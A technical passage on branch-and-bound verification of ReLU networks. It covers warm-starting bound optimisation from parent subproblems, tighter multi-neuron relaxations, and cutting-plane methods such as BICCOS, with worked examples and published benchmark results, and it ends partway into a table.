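Any slopes between 0 and 1 and any non-negative split multipliers give a valid bound, regardless of where they came from, as long as the intermediate bounds hold in the child. Bunel and colleagues note that the same is true of any multipliers in Lagrangian decomposition. Poor values can therefore make the child's bound loose, but they can't lead to a false proof.

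The verifier can store the inherited values with fewer digits, since a rounded slope is still valid if it stays between 0 and 1. It can also fall back on the root's values if it runs out of memory. Because the bound is valid before the first step of gradient ascent, the verifier can compute it once with the inherited values and discard the child immediately if the result is positive.

### What an inherited slope saves

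The three-ReLU network from the earlier sections shows how much the start can matter:

f = 1.25 − max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + 2 max(x₁, 0).

Its root bound is −0.75, with a slope of 1/2 on the third ReLU. Suppose the verifier fixes the first ReLU as inactive and keeps the root's intermediate bounds. The first ReLU now outputs 0, so only the second needs a cap, and

f ≥ 0.25 + (2α − 1/2)x₁ + x₂/2.

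The minimum over the box is −0.25 − |2α − 1/2|. The inherited slope of 1/2 gives −0.75, the same as the parent's bound. CROWN's slope of 1 gives −1.75. The best slope is 1/4, which gives −0.25. (A multiplier on the new split doesn't help here.)

With Wang and colleagues' step sizes, a cold start takes about eight steps to move the slope from 1 to 1/4. After five steps, its bound is −0.79, still slightly below the parent's. The inherited slope starts only a third as far from 1/4 and gets close to it in two or three steps.

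The table adds the other child of this split and the two children of the inactive child. Each subproblem inherits its parent's best slope.

| Splits so far | Bound with slope 1 | Bound with inherited slope | Best bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | −1.75 | −0.75 (slope 1/2) | −0.25 (slope 1/4) |
| First ReLU active | −0.75 | −0.75 (slope 1/2) | −0.25 (slope 3/4) |
| First and second inactive | −0.75 | 0.75 (slope 1/4) | 1.25 (slope 0) |
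| First inactive, second active | −0.75 | −0.25 (slope 1/4) | 0.25 (slope 1/2) |

In the second row, the warm start has no advantage because 1/2 and 1 are equally far from the best slope. In the third row, the inherited slope proves the subproblem without any steps, while a cold start would need several. The last row shows that the nearest ancestor isn't always the best source for the starting slope. The parent's slope of 1/4 needs two more steps to prove that subproblem, but the root's slope of 1/2 would have proved it immediately.

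In this example, the 20 steps that Wang and colleagues use are enough to get close to the best slope from either starting point. Real networks have thousands of slopes that depend on each other, and 20 steps may leave many of them far from their best values. In those networks, the starting point affects the bound itself as well as the time it takes to compute.

### New multipliers and the parent's bound

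Inheritance is less straightforward for the ReLU that the verifier has just split, because the child no longer uses the parent's slope for it and needs a split multiplier that the parent didn't have. Starting this multiplier at 0 can make the child's bound worse than its parent's, even though 0 is the obvious choice because it leaves the expression unchanged.

Suppose the verifier splits the third ReLU first and takes the inactive child. The third ReLU outputs 0, the two caps still add up to x₁ + 2, and the split requires x₁ ≤ 0. With a multiplier β on this constraint,

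f ≥ −0.75 + (β − 1)x₁,

and the minimum over the box is −0.75 − |β − 1|. With β = 0 the bound is −1.75, a full unit below the parent's. With β = 1 it is −0.75 again, which is also the best possible value. With Wang and colleagues' step sizes for multipliers, 20 steps from 0 bring β to only 0.83. The child's bound would then be −0.92, still below its parent's.

The bound drops because the parent's slope was doing useful work. At the root, the third ReLU's lower line contributed 2 · (1/2) · x₁ = x₁, which cancelled the −x₁ from the caps. The split removes this line, and only the new multiplier can replace it. In general, let c be the positive coefficient on the ReLU's output in the parent's backward pass and α the parent's slope. The parent's expression then contains cαz. The child has the same term if its multiplier starts at

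- β = cα in the inactive child, where the ReLU itself contributes nothing
- β = c(1 − α) in the active child, where the ReLU contributes cz and the multiplier subtracts βz.

In the example, c = 2 and α = 1/2, so both children should start at β = 1. The verifier already computes c in the parent's backward pass, so finding this starting value takes almost no extra work.

If c is negative, the parent used the cap, and a multiplier of 0 is a safe start, at least in the first hidden layer. The ReLU's exact line lies on or below the cap throughout the input range, so replacing the cap with that line cannot lower the expression. This is why the inherited slope gave exactly −0.75, with no drop, after the split on the first ReLU.

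A simpler safeguard is to keep the larger of the parent's bound and the child's, since both hold for the child. De Palma and colleagues say that branch and bound relies on a child's bound being at least as tight as its parent's. A bound computed with a limited number of gradient steps can be looser than the parent's, so the verifier has to compare the two to guarantee this.

Keeping the larger number corrects the recorded bound but not the variables. In the example, the verifier would record −0.75 for the child but store a multiplier that gives −0.92, and the child's own children would start from that multiplier. A good starting value for β avoids this problem.

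Once a multiplier exists, later subproblems can start from its value, as they can with a slope. In the earlier leaf with f = 1.25 + x₁ − x₂, the multiplier on x₁ ≥ 0 needed 18 steps from 0 before the bound was positive. If the verifier instead reaches that leaf by splitting the third ReLU, then the first, then the second, the leaf's parent has a best multiplier of 1/2, and the leaf needs only six steps from there.

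### Why dual solvers inherit more easily

In Lagrangian decomposition, a child can use its parent's multipliers unchanged, including the one for the ReLU that was just split. For given multipliers ρ, the bound is the minimum of a function over all values that the relaxation allows. A split reduces the allowed values for one ReLU from a triangle to one of the triangle's edges and doesn't change the function. The minimum over a smaller set can't be lower, so with the same ρ the child's bound is never below its parent's. The same argument applies to Lagrangian relaxation, where a split shrinks the intervals that the variables range over.

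At the root of the example, the best multipliers are ρ = (1/2, 1/2, −1). If the third ReLU becomes inactive, its term in the minimum is −z₃ with z₃ between −1 and 0. This term's smallest value is 0, the same as before the split, so the bound stays at −0.75. The verifier doesn't have to work out a starting value for β because ρ already contains that information.

Inheritance also lets progress accumulate along a branch. De Palma and colleagues used 100 proximal iterations per subproblem. With that setting, the multipliers ten splits below the root have been through 1,100 iterations, instead of the 100 they would get from a cold start, although each set of 100 was run on a slightly different problem.

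Propagation with fixed slopes can't start a child's bound from its parent's solution. It computes each slope from the ReLU's current range, so only the ranges carry over from the parent. De Palma and colleagues give this as a reason for the method's poor results inside their search.

This is plausible, but the comparison can't show how much inheritance contributed. The proximal solver also optimised its multipliers and used the split constraints, and it would have kept both advantages even with a cold start at every subproblem.

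### What to reset

The parent's variables are a good starting point for the child, but the optimiser often needs different settings, because a step size that suits a start far from the optimum can be too large for a closer one. In the child with the first ReLU inactive, a step of 0.5 from a cold start lowers the slope from 1 to 1/2 and raises the bound from −1.75 to −0.75. The same step from the inherited slope of 1/2 overshoots the best value of 1/4 and ends at 0, leaving the bound at −0.75.

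De Palma and colleagues therefore used smaller initial steps inside the search, starting the supergradient methods at a step size of 0.001 instead of the 0.01 they used in experiments without splitting. Both schedules ended at 0.0001. Outside the search, they ran the proximal solver with momentum, which adds part of the previous update to the next one, and raised the proximal weight from 10 to 500. Inside the search, they removed momentum and fixed the weight at 100.

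Momentum from the parent can point the wrong way. After the split on the first ReLU, both children inherit a slope of 1/2, but the best slope is 1/4 in one and 3/4 in the other, so the direction of the parent's last updates is wrong for one of them. Adam's running averages of past gradients and of their squares have the same problem. Clearing them for each child avoids it and saves memory, since the two averages take twice as much space as the variables.

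The same caution applies when a solver starts one dual from the solution to another. For a relaxation tighter than the triangle, De Palma and colleagues first ran 500 iterations on an easier dual, with a step size that fell from 0.01 to 0.0001. They then reset the step size to 0.001 and continued on the harder dual. When they later added more dual variables, they left the step size as it was.

The proximal solver needs starting values for the neurons as well as the multipliers. The neuron values are easier to recompute than to inherit, so the solver gets them by minimising the decomposition's function at the starting multipliers. If the verifier has recomputed the intermediate bounds, it also has to update the caps and drop the slopes of any ReLUs that have become stable.

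### Reusing the basis of a linear program

LP solvers can also start a child from its parent's solution, which is standard practice in integer programming. The simplex method describes a corner of the feasible region by a basis, a record of which variables are at one of their limits and which ones the equations then determine. The solver can calculate the corner and a set of dual values from the basis.

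If the verifier keeps the root's intermediate bounds, a ReLU split changes only limits in the LP, so the parent's dual values still give a valid bound for the child. But the parent's optimal corner may violate the new limits. The dual simplex method suits this case because it starts from valid dual values and removes the violations one pivot at a time. Its bound starts no lower than the parent's and never falls, and the solver can stop as soon as the bound is positive.

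In the example, every solution of the root LP has x₁ = 0 and an output of 0 from the third ReLU. If the third ReLU becomes inactive, these solutions satisfy the new limits and are still optimal, so the solver confirms the bound of −0.75 without pivoting. If the first ReLU becomes inactive instead, its output has to be 0, but it is at least 0.5 in every root solution, so the solver has to pivot until the bound reaches −0.25.

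Recomputing the intermediate bounds makes the parent's basis less useful because the new bounds change the coefficients of the caps. The dual values calculated from the old basis may then violate the dual's constraints, in which case the solver has to repair them before it can continue. The search order also affects how much work the solver can reuse. A verifier that always takes the subproblem with the lowest bound often jumps to a distant part of the tree, where it has to load another basis and factorise a new matrix. If it goes straight from a parent to its child, it can keep its current factorisation.

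De Palma and colleagues say that their Gurobi baselines reuse earlier solutions when possible, but they describe this reuse only between the nine margins of a single image. Between margins, the objective changes and the constraints stay the same, which is the reverse of what happens after a split. If the LPs inside their search started from scratch, that would account for some of the LP's slowness in the comparison with dual solvers.

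### The memory that inheritance takes

If a child inherits only the variables for the final bound, they take little memory, as the earlier estimate of batch memory showed for slopes and split multipliers. Lagrangian decomposition needs one multiplier per ReLU, and Lagrangian relaxation needs two. An LP basis for a network like Base takes only a few kilobytes, because the status of each variable or constraint fits in two bits.

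The verifier needs much more memory if it also optimises the intermediate bounds after each split and starts from the parent's slopes for those bounds. Each intermediate bound has its own backward pass, which can use a separate slope for every ReLU in the earlier layers. On Base, the second layer has 1,024 ReLUs with two bounds each, and each bound can have 2,048 slopes, one for every ReLU in the first layer. That makes 4.2 million slopes, and the third layer adds 0.6 million. The table gives the storage per subproblem at 4 bytes per slope, assuming that every ReLU is unstable.

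| Network | Slopes for the final bound | Slopes for all intermediate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 13 kB | 19 MB |
| Wide | 25 kB | 72 MB |
| Deep | 27 kB | 131 MB |

A list of 12,000 subproblems of Base would need 0.15 gigabytes for the final bound's slopes and about 230 gigabytes for the others. These figures are upper limits, because a verifier can skip stable ReLUs and connections that don't exist. Skipping those connections alone reduces the 19 megabytes for Base to 3.5. The verifier can also make all the neurons in a layer share one set of slopes, which keeps the bounds valid but may loosen them.

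None of this is necessary if the verifier computes the intermediate bounds only at the root. All subproblems then use the same ranges, and the slopes used to compute them are no longer needed once the root is finished.

### How much warm starts save in practice

Experiments comparing warm and cold starts in the same verifier seem to be rare, even in work from 2025 and 2026. In 2020, Bunel and colleagues started all three of their dual solvers from the parent's solution, and De Palma and colleagues did the same in later experiments, but neither group reports cold runs for comparison. Their rankings of the dual solvers are fair in this respect because every solver started warm, but the number of iterations this saved is unknown.

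A useful test would change only the starting values, keeping the order of the splits and the number of steps the same, and use properties that both versions settle, so that timeouts don't distort the counts. It would repeat this comparison with different numbers of steps, because with enough steps both starts reach nearly the same bound. The benefit should be largest for deep trees with few steps per subproblem, since a property that takes only a few splits leaves little to inherit.

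Warm starts also make it harder to estimate how much each split improves the bound, and De Palma and colleagues' formula for the size of a subtree depends on that estimate. A child that inherits its parent's multipliers continues the parent's unfinished optimisation, so part of the rise in the bound comes from the extra iterations and would have happened without a split. Suppose the solver stops at −0.90 at the root of the example and then reaches −0.75 in the child with the third ReLU inactive. The measured gain is 0.15, although this split gains nothing when both bounds are exact. The gains from extra iterations disappear once the multipliers are close to their best values, so an estimate from the first few levels can underestimate the size of the remaining tree.

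## Relaxations tighter than the single-neuron linear program

With fixed intermediate bounds, none of the final bounds described so far can exceed the triangle LP's value. Once a solver is close to that value, more iterations barely improve the bound, so the verifier has to split. Researchers have also tried to raise the limit by adding constraints to the relaxation. These constraints capture how a ReLU's output depends on the separate inputs of its linear layer and how the outputs of several ReLUs depend on each other, both of which the triangle leaves out.

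### One ReLU with several inputs

The triangle bounds a ReLU's output y using only its input z, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Suppose y = max(x₁ + x₂, 0), with x₁ and x₂ both between −1 and 1. Then z lies between −2 and 2, and the triangle's upper bound is y ≤ z/2 + 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, z is 0, so the bound allows y = 1 although the true output is 0.

The cap can't be tightened using z alone, because a convex region that contains two points also contains their midpoint. The region must contain (z, y) = (−2, 0) and (2, 2), so it must also contain (0, 1). But the input (1, −1), where z = 0, is a corner of the box, so it isn't a weighted average of other inputs. A relaxation that treats x₁ and x₂ separately can therefore require y = 0 there.

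Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, describe the smallest convex region for a ReLU together with its linear layer, given a box for the layer's inputs. In the example, it replaces the cap with two constraints:

y ≤ x₁ + 1 and y ≤ x₂ + 1.

The old cap is the average of these two, so it is weaker wherever x₁ and x₂ differ. If z is the sum of n such inputs, half at 1 and half at −1, the old cap allows an output of n/2, although the true output is 0. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that the gap can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

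A small network shows the effect on the final bound:

f = 0.5 − max(x₁ + x₂, 0) + max(x₂ + 1, 0).

The second ReLU's input is never negative, so f = 1.5 − y + x₂. The triangle LP gives a lower bound of −0.5, at the corner (1, −1). Adding the constraint y ≤ x₂ + 1 raises the bound to 0.5, which is the true minimum. Splitting the first ReLU would also prove the property, so the constraint saves one level of splitting here.

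### Finding the right constraint among exponentially many

Anderson, Huchette and colleagues had already described the same region in 2020, using the variable t from the mixed-integer formulation, which is 0 for an inactive ReLU and 1 for an active one. Let mⱼ and Mⱼ be the smallest and largest values of wⱼxⱼ, the contribution of input j to z, and let b be the bias. For every subset I of the inputs, the ReLU satisfies

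y ≤ Σ (wⱼxⱼ − (1 − t)mⱼ) + t(b + Σ Mⱼ),

where the first sum runs over the inputs in I and the second over the others. This is easy to check. If t = 0, the right-hand side is a sum of terms wⱼxⱼ − mⱼ, none of which is negative, and y is 0. If t = 1, the right-hand side is z with some contributions replaced by their largest values, so it is at least z.

A ReLU with n inputs has 2^n such constraints. The empty subset and the full subset give the two upper limits of the ordinary mixed-integer formulation, with interval bounds for l and u. The other subsets give new constraints. A ReLU in the second layer of the Base network has 128 inputs and therefore about 3 × 10^38 constraints.

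No solver could list them all, but finding the one that a given point violates most is easy. Each input contributes to the right-hand side separately, so the search only has to put each input wherever it makes the total smaller. Input j belongs in I if

wⱼxⱼ ≤ (1 − t)mⱼ + tMⱼ.

That takes one comparison per input. At the corner (1, −1) with t = 1/2, the right-hand side is 0 for both inputs. x₁ contributes 1, so the rule leaves it out, and x₂ contributes −1, so the rule includes it. The result is y ≤ x₂ + 1, the constraint that determined the bound above.

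An LP solver can therefore solve the triangle relaxation, add the most violated constraints and solve again. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also built a propagation method that picks its linear bounds from this family, and they report that it verified more than the triangle LP. De Palma and colleagues caution that the method uses only two constraints per neuron at a time, so its bounds may also be looser than the LP's.

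The formula uses only the box of the previous layer's outputs, but propagation often gives tighter intermediate bounds on z. De Palma and colleagues show that omitting these bounds can make the relaxation looser than the triangle, so they keep the triangle's constraints alongside the new ones.

### Two dual solvers for the tighter relaxation

In the dual, every constraint becomes a non-negative multiplier, so the exponential number of constraints becomes an exponential number of variables. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets*, handle this by leaving nearly all of them at 0. Their solver, Active Set, first optimises the multipliers for the triangle relaxation in its mixed-integer form. Used alone, this stage is called the Big-M solver. Active Set then repeats three steps:

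1. It minimises the dual's inner function. Every neuron value and every t moves to one end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient.
2. At regular intervals, it runs the search at this minimiser and adds multipliers for the most violated constraints.
3. It moves all active multipliers in the direction that raises the bound and resets negative ones to 0.

As with the other dual solvers, every step gives a valid bound. But each step takes longer than a Big-M step, because the solver has to multiply by weight matrices in which every neuron has its own subset of inputs. In a convolutional layer, this means the filter changes with its position in the image. Standard software doesn't support this, so De Palma and colleagues wrote their own implementation.

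Time and memory grow with the number of subsets the solver has added. One round of additions to Base's second layer stores a choice for each of 128 inputs to each of 1,024 ReLUs, or about 131,000 entries per subproblem. A constraint built from the root's ranges is valid throughout the tree, since every subproblem's inputs lie in the root's box. But the most violated constraints differ between subproblems, so a large batch of subproblems needs many sets of constraints.

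Saddle Point, their other solver, avoids this growth because it needs only certain sums of the multipliers, about as many as there are neurons. At each step it finds the most violated constraint, moves part of the way towards a solution that uses it, and updates the sums without storing the constraint. This requires capping the multipliers, and if a cap is too low, the bound can't reach the relaxation's true value.

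At the root, the tighter relaxation improved bounds quickly. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, 600 iterations of Active Set, after 500 of the Big-M solver, gave better average bounds than Gurobi with one added constraint per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. Active Set also gave better bounds in less time than Gurobi when it ran on a CPU, so the GPU doesn't explain the whole difference. Even 80 iterations of Active Set gave markedly better bounds than the Big-M solver did in the same time. Saddle Point had to run longer before it was competitive.

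### Tightening by degrees inside the search

De Palma and colleagues then put these solvers into BaBSR and ran it on the 100 OVAL properties for each network, with an Nvidia Titan Xp and a one-hour limit. Gurobi, on six CPU cores, used the triangle LP for subproblems that looked easy and added one constraint per neuron for the others. The last column is the average time divided by the average number of subproblems.

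| Network | Final bound | Time (s) | Subproblems | Timed out | Time per subproblem (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Big-M | 827 | 68,582 | 19% | 12 |
| Base | Active Set, 100 iterations | 422 | 9,472 | 7% | 45 |
| Base | Gurobi with added constraints | 949 | 1,572 | 15% | 604 |
| Wide | Big-M | 534 | 35,877 | 12% | 15 |
| Wide | Active Set, 100 iterations | 170 | 1,873 | 3% | 91 |
| Wide | Gurobi with added constraints | 762 | 514 | 6% | 1,483 |
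| Deep | Big-M | 253 | 9,347 | 4% | 27 |
| Deep | Active Set, 100 iterations | 227 | 2,302 | 2% | 99 |
| Deep | Gurobi with added constraints | 800 | 392 | 2% | 2,042 |

On Base, Active Set took 3.7 times as long per subproblem as Big-M but bounded 7.2 times fewer subproblems, so it halved the total time. On Wide, it took 6.1 times as long per subproblem and bounded 19 times fewer. On Deep, the extra time per subproblem nearly offset the time saved by bounding fewer of them.

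Most of the gain came from hard properties. On Base, Active Set settled 93 properties and Big-M settled 81, with average times for settled properties of 183 and 176 seconds. On Deep, Active Set's average was also higher, at 158 seconds against 114 for Big-M. It was clearly lower only on Wide.

In a second experiment, De Palma and colleagues used BaBSR with Big-M for easy subproblems and a tighter bound for hard ones, and varied how long the tighter solver ran. Each cell gives the average time, with the number of subproblems in brackets.

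| Tighter bound | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Set, 100 iterations | 415 s (10,449) | 163 s (2,402) | 200 s (2,710) |
| Active Set, 600 iterations | 360 s (4,806) | 181 s (1,404) | 148 s (1,062) |
| Active Set, 1,650 iterations | 463 s (7,485) | 286 s (1,635) | 251 s (1,119) |
| Saddle Point, 1,000 iterations | 382 s (5,673) | 417 s (1,901) | 541 s (2,552) |
| Saddle Point, 4,000 iterations | 435 s (4,860) | 403 s (1,703) | 483 s (1,444) |

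On Base and Deep, tightening the bounds sped up the search up to a point, then slowed it. On Wide, it slowed the search from the start, and going from 100 to 600 iterations made the search 11% slower even though it removed 42% of the subproblems.

Going from 600 to 1,650 iterations even increased the number of subproblems on all three networks, probably because of how the verifier chooses a solver rather than because the bounds got worse. The verifier switches to the tighter solver only where it estimates that the smaller tree will save more time than the solver adds. More iterations make that solver slower, so the verifier uses it on fewer subproblems and has to split more of the others, which it bounds with Big-M.

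BaDNB, which used only the triangle relaxation, soon reduced the value of these gains. On the same properties and GPU model, it was faster than all of these versions on Base and Deep and about as fast as the best of them on Wide. It had a better rule for choosing splits, which BaBSR's version of Active Set lacked. This is consistent with the break-even inequality, in which a larger gain per split makes a tighter bound less valuable. Active Set might still have helped BaDNB too.

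### Several ReLUs at once

The constraints of Anderson and colleagues still treat each ReLU separately. On the three-ReLU network from the earlier sections,

f = 1.25 − max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + 2 max(x₁, 0),

they leave the root bound at −0.75. At x₁ = x₂ = 0 they permit y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 1, because each value is possible for a mixture of corners. The mixtures are different, though: y₁ needs the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while y₂ needs (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

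A constraint on both outputs together removes this solution. The expression y₁ + y₂ − x₁ takes four forms, depending on which of the two ReLUs are active: x₁, x₂, −x₂ or −x₁. None of these exceeds 1, so

y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 1.

The two separate caps add up to x₁ + 2. With the joint constraint, f ≥ 0.25 − x₁ + 2 max(x₁, 0) = 0.25 + |x₁|, so the root bound is the true minimum, 0.25, and the verifier proves the property without splitting.

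Choosing which ReLUs to combine is difficult. Base's second layer has over 500,000 pairs of ReLUs, and a group of k ReLUs has up to 2^k combinations of active and inactive states. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore combine only two or three neurons at a time. They pick them from a single layer, using a score adapted from a rule for choosing splits. They reason that a neuron worth splitting has loose single-neuron bounds.

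For the chosen neurons, they consider constraints of the form

Σ εₖ(yₖ − sₖzₖ) ≤ d,

where sₖ is the slope of a linear bound on neuron k and εₖ is −1, 0 or 1. The joint constraint above fits this form, with both ε at 1 and both slopes at 1/2. For a given choice of slopes, two neurons give four directions with more than one nonzero ε, three give 20 and four give 72. To find d, the program computes a bound for each combination of active and inactive states and keeps the loosest, as in the example. It then solves LPs with the new constraints to narrow the ranges of the network's neurons, and repeats the process up to ten times.

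The verifier does all this before the first split and then uses DeepPoly, because repeating the procedure in every subproblem would take too long. The search reuses the narrower ranges, so the method neither adds multipliers to the final bounds computed later nor slows them down.

Shmuel and Katz added the partial method, which uses joint constraints for only some neurons, to Marabou, a verifier built around a logic solver. They tested it on 344 robustness properties of fully connected digit classifiers, with a limit of just under four hours each. Marabou solved 202 properties with DeepPoly alone, 301 with the partial method and 94 with joint constraints for nearly all neurons. About two-thirds of the partial method's gain of 99 over DeepPoly came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the count rose from 33 to 98. On another network, which also multiplies neuron values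 together, constraining nearly all neurons worked best, solving all 36 properties against 29 for the partial method. DeepPoly alone was faster on dozens of easy properties. Because DeepPoly's slopes are fixed, the experiment does not show how much the joint constraints would add to a verifier with optimised slopes and split multipliers.

Semidefinite programming offers a more systematic way to relate neurons. The relaxation adds a variable for the product of every pair of neuron values and requires the matrix of these products to be positive semidefinite, as it would be if computed from actual neuron values. According to De Palma and colleagues, a 2018 formulation by Raghunathan and colleagues can represent interactions within a layer this way.

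In the three-ReLU network, z₁² + z₂² = 2x₁² + 2x₂² ≤ 4, so |z₁| + |z₂| is at most 2√2. A ReLU's output is (z + |z|)/2, so y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + √2. This constraint raises the root bound from the triangle LP's −0.75 to about −0.16, which is still too low for a proof.

The products make this bound computationally demanding inside a search. A full matrix for Base's 3,172 ReLUs has about ten million entries, or 40 megabytes at 4 bytes each, and a batch of 300 subproblems would need 12 gigabytes for the matrices alone. Semidefinite bounds also have specialised dual solvers, which De Palma and colleagues report are much faster than general-purpose ones.

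### Adding any linear constraint to propagation

A verifier doesn't need a new solver for each kind of constraint. GCP-CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, extends β-CROWN's backward pass to arbitrary cutting planes. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* gives the general form as

h·z + g·y + q·t ≤ d,

where z, y and t can come from any layers. The verifier multiplies the difference between the two sides by some β ≥ 0 and adds it to the expression it is bounding, just as it does for a split.

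For the joint constraint in the three-ReLU network, this means adding β(y₁ + y₂ − x₁ − 1). With a slope of 1/2 on the third ReLU, the bound becomes −0.75 + β for β up to 1, so it reaches 0.25 at β = 1. The same paper updates these multipliers with a step size of 0.02 that shrinks by 2% per step. Twenty steps from 0 would raise the bound only to −0.42, so the full benefit would appear only if later subproblems inherited the multiplier.

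The terms in z and y simply change the coefficients in the backward pass, but t needs more care because ordinary propagation has no such variable. Suppose a ReLU's output has coefficient −c, with c positive, and the cuts contribute a total of rt. The mixed-integer formulation gives two upper limits on y, ut and z − l(1 − t). The verifier applies a weight p to the second and c − p to the first, and chooses p so that t cancels:

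p = (cu − r)/(u − l).

With r = 0, this is the ordinary cap. A cut therefore tilts the cap by an amount that depends on the cut's multiplier. If p would fall below 0 or rise above c, the verifier sets p to that limit and sets t to whichever of 0 and 1 gives the lower value. The bound still has an explicit formula, so the GPU can compute it without an LP solver.

Each gradient step then multiplies by the matrices of cut coefficients, and each subproblem stores one multiplier per cut. The coefficients are the same for every subproblem if the cuts are valid for the whole problem.

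GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from a commercial mixed-integer solver running on a CPU. The solver generates general-purpose cuts for its own search, and GCP-CROWN uses them in bound propagation. On large networks, the solver may find no cuts before time runs out.

### Cuts from subproblems already proved

BICCOS, the method introduced in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, gets its cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the subproblem where ReLUs 1 and 3 are both inactive. A counterexample can't lie there, so the rest of the search may assume

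t₁ + t₃ ≥ 1.

In general, if the proved subproblem has a set A of active splits and a set B of inactive ones, the cut is

Σ tᵢ over A − Σ tᵢ over B ≤ |A| − 1.

Unlike most cutting planes, the cut excludes real inputs, but only inputs for which the verifier has already proved the property. It can also tighten the bound of a subproblem in which neither ReLU has been split, by removing relaxed solutions such as t₁ = 0.2 and t₃ = 0.3. Verifiers based on logic solvers learn similar facts, but use them to rule out combinations of splits, not to tighten bounds elsewhere.

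Used directly, though, such a cut is useless in the tree that produced it. Every other open subproblem took the opposite side of some split on the proved path, so it already satisfies the cut, for example by having t₁ = 1 or t₃ = 1.

BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut. It takes the splits whose multiplier is 0, drops some of those that raised the bound least, and bounds the larger subproblem that results. If the bound is still positive, the shorter cut is valid.

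Suppose the verifier splits the third ReLU of the three-ReLU network first, which is the poor order from earlier. In the leaf where all three are active, f is 1.25 everywhere, and all the multipliers are 0. The third split didn't raise the bound, so BICCOS drops it, and the bound is still 1.25 with the third ReLU unstable. The cut shrinks from t₁ + t₂ + t₃ ≤ 2 to t₁ + t₂ ≤ 1. In the other half of the tree, where the third ReLU is inactive, the shorter cut forces t₂ = 0 once the verifier makes the first ReLU active. This raises the bound from −0.25 to 0.25, so one extra bound computation saves two subproblems.

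The same cut does nothing at the root, where every optimal solution of the LP has t₁ + t₂ = 1.

BICCOS also looks for cuts before the main search by growing several shallow trees with different splits. Subproblems in one tree don't automatically satisfy a cut from another, so the cut can help there even if it isn't shortened. The verifier then keeps the tree it has expanded most often and discards the rest. During the main search, it explores subproblems nearest the root first because they have fewer splits and give shorter cuts.

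GCP-CROWN originally couldn't handle cuts on a variable that a split had already fixed. BICCOS changes the backward pass to treat such variables as constants, so all subproblems can use the same list of cuts unchanged.

### What the cuts saved

The BICCOS paper compares these methods on an Nvidia H100, using the same rule for choosing splits. The table isolates the effect of cuts from the mixed-integer solver (GCP-CROWN) and cuts inferred from proved subproblems by leaving out the preliminary search over several trees. The networks in the first two rows classify CIFAR-10 images. The subproblem and cut counts are averages over the proved properties that needed splitting.

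| Benchmark | Method | Proved | Time (s) | Subproblems | Cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | β-CROWN | 45.5% | 5.2 | 63,810 | 0 |
| CNN-A-Adv | Solver cuts | 48.5% | 4.8 | 28,559 | 353 |
| CNN-A-Adv | Inferred cuts | 47.5% | 4.9 | 18,614 | 169 |
| CNN-B-Adv | β-CROWN | 47.5% | 6.4 | 18,106 | 0 |
| CNN-B-Adv | Solver cuts | 49.0% | 10.1 | 17,310 | 274 |
| CNN-B-Adv | Inferred cuts | 52.0% | 8.2 | 9,804 | 163 |
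| oval22 | β-CROWN | 66.7% | 23.3 | 36,299 | 0 |
| oval22 | Solver cuts | 83.3% | 32.1 | 13,182 | 5,635 |
| oval22 | Inferred cuts | 73.3% | 18.8 | 10,589 | 148 |
| cifar100-2024 | β-CROWN | 59.5% | 15.5 | 1,886 | 0 |
| cifar100-2024 | Solver cuts | 59.5% | 19.3 | 1,884 | 0 |
| cifar100-2024 | Inferred cuts | 62.5% | 12.7 | 1,465 | 129 |

Each row averages only over properties that its own method proved, so the share proved is the safest comparison.

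On oval22, the search proved 25 of 30 properties with the solver's cuts and 22 with the inferred ones. On cifar100-2024, which has much larger networks, the solver found no cuts, and waiting for it made the search 25% slower. The inferred cuts still raised the number of properties proved there from 119 to 125, about as many as Zhou and colleagues proved with clipping.

The results were less favorable for MN-BaB, a 2022 verifier that uses multi-neuron constraints within branch and bound. It proved 42.5% on CNN-A-Adv in an average of 68 seconds. On a similar network, CNN-A-Mix, it proved 35% in 140 seconds, while β-CROWN proved 42.5% in under 5 seconds. MN-BaB's time limit was 600 seconds per property, and β-CROWN's was 200. The MN-BaB figures come from an earlier paper, so its software and hardware also differed. Without subproblem counts, it is impossible to tell how much its constraints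 shrank the trees.

BICCOS's default setting decides automatically whether to add solver cuts and the preliminary search. This setting raised the share proved to 49% on CNN-A-Adv, 54.5% on CNN-B-Adv and 86.7% on oval22, although the average time on oval22 rose to 60 seconds. On a network for handwritten digits, the inferred cuts alone proved 76.5% of the images in an average of 5.6 seconds, while the default setting proved 75.5% in 13.4 seconds. Given the known counterexamples, no verifier could prove more than 76.5%.

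## Cheap bounds first, tight bounds for hard subproblems

Active Set halved the running time on one network but cut it by only a tenth on another. Even within one search tree, many subproblems need only a loose bound. A verifier can therefore use stratified bounding, which applies a fast method by default and a tight one to the subproblems it predicts will be hard. It has to make this prediction before the size of the tree is known.

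### Switching a whole subtree

De Palma and colleagues turned the break-even inequality into a rule that runs during the search:

1. At the root, the verifier computes both the cheap and the tight bound. The difference between them is Δ.
2. After each split, it updates i, a moving average of the gains along that branch.
3. Before it bounds a new subproblem, it uses Δ, i and the parent's cheap bound l to estimate how large the subtree would be under each method.
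4. If the cheap method's subtree is more than c times as large as the tight method's, where c is the cost ratio, the verifier marks the subproblem as hard. It then uses the tight method there and everywhere below.

The verifier has to choose a method before it bounds the child, so it uses the parent's bound. This makes both subtrees look about one level too deep, which hardly changes the ratio of their sizes.

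As an illustration, suppose the root's cheap bound is −2, the tight bound is −1.6, and the tight method takes four times as long. The moving average gives equal weight to the latest gain and the previous average. Along one branch, the splits gain less and less:

| Splits so far | Latest gain | Average gain (i) | Cheap bound | Subtree, cheap | Subtree, tight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
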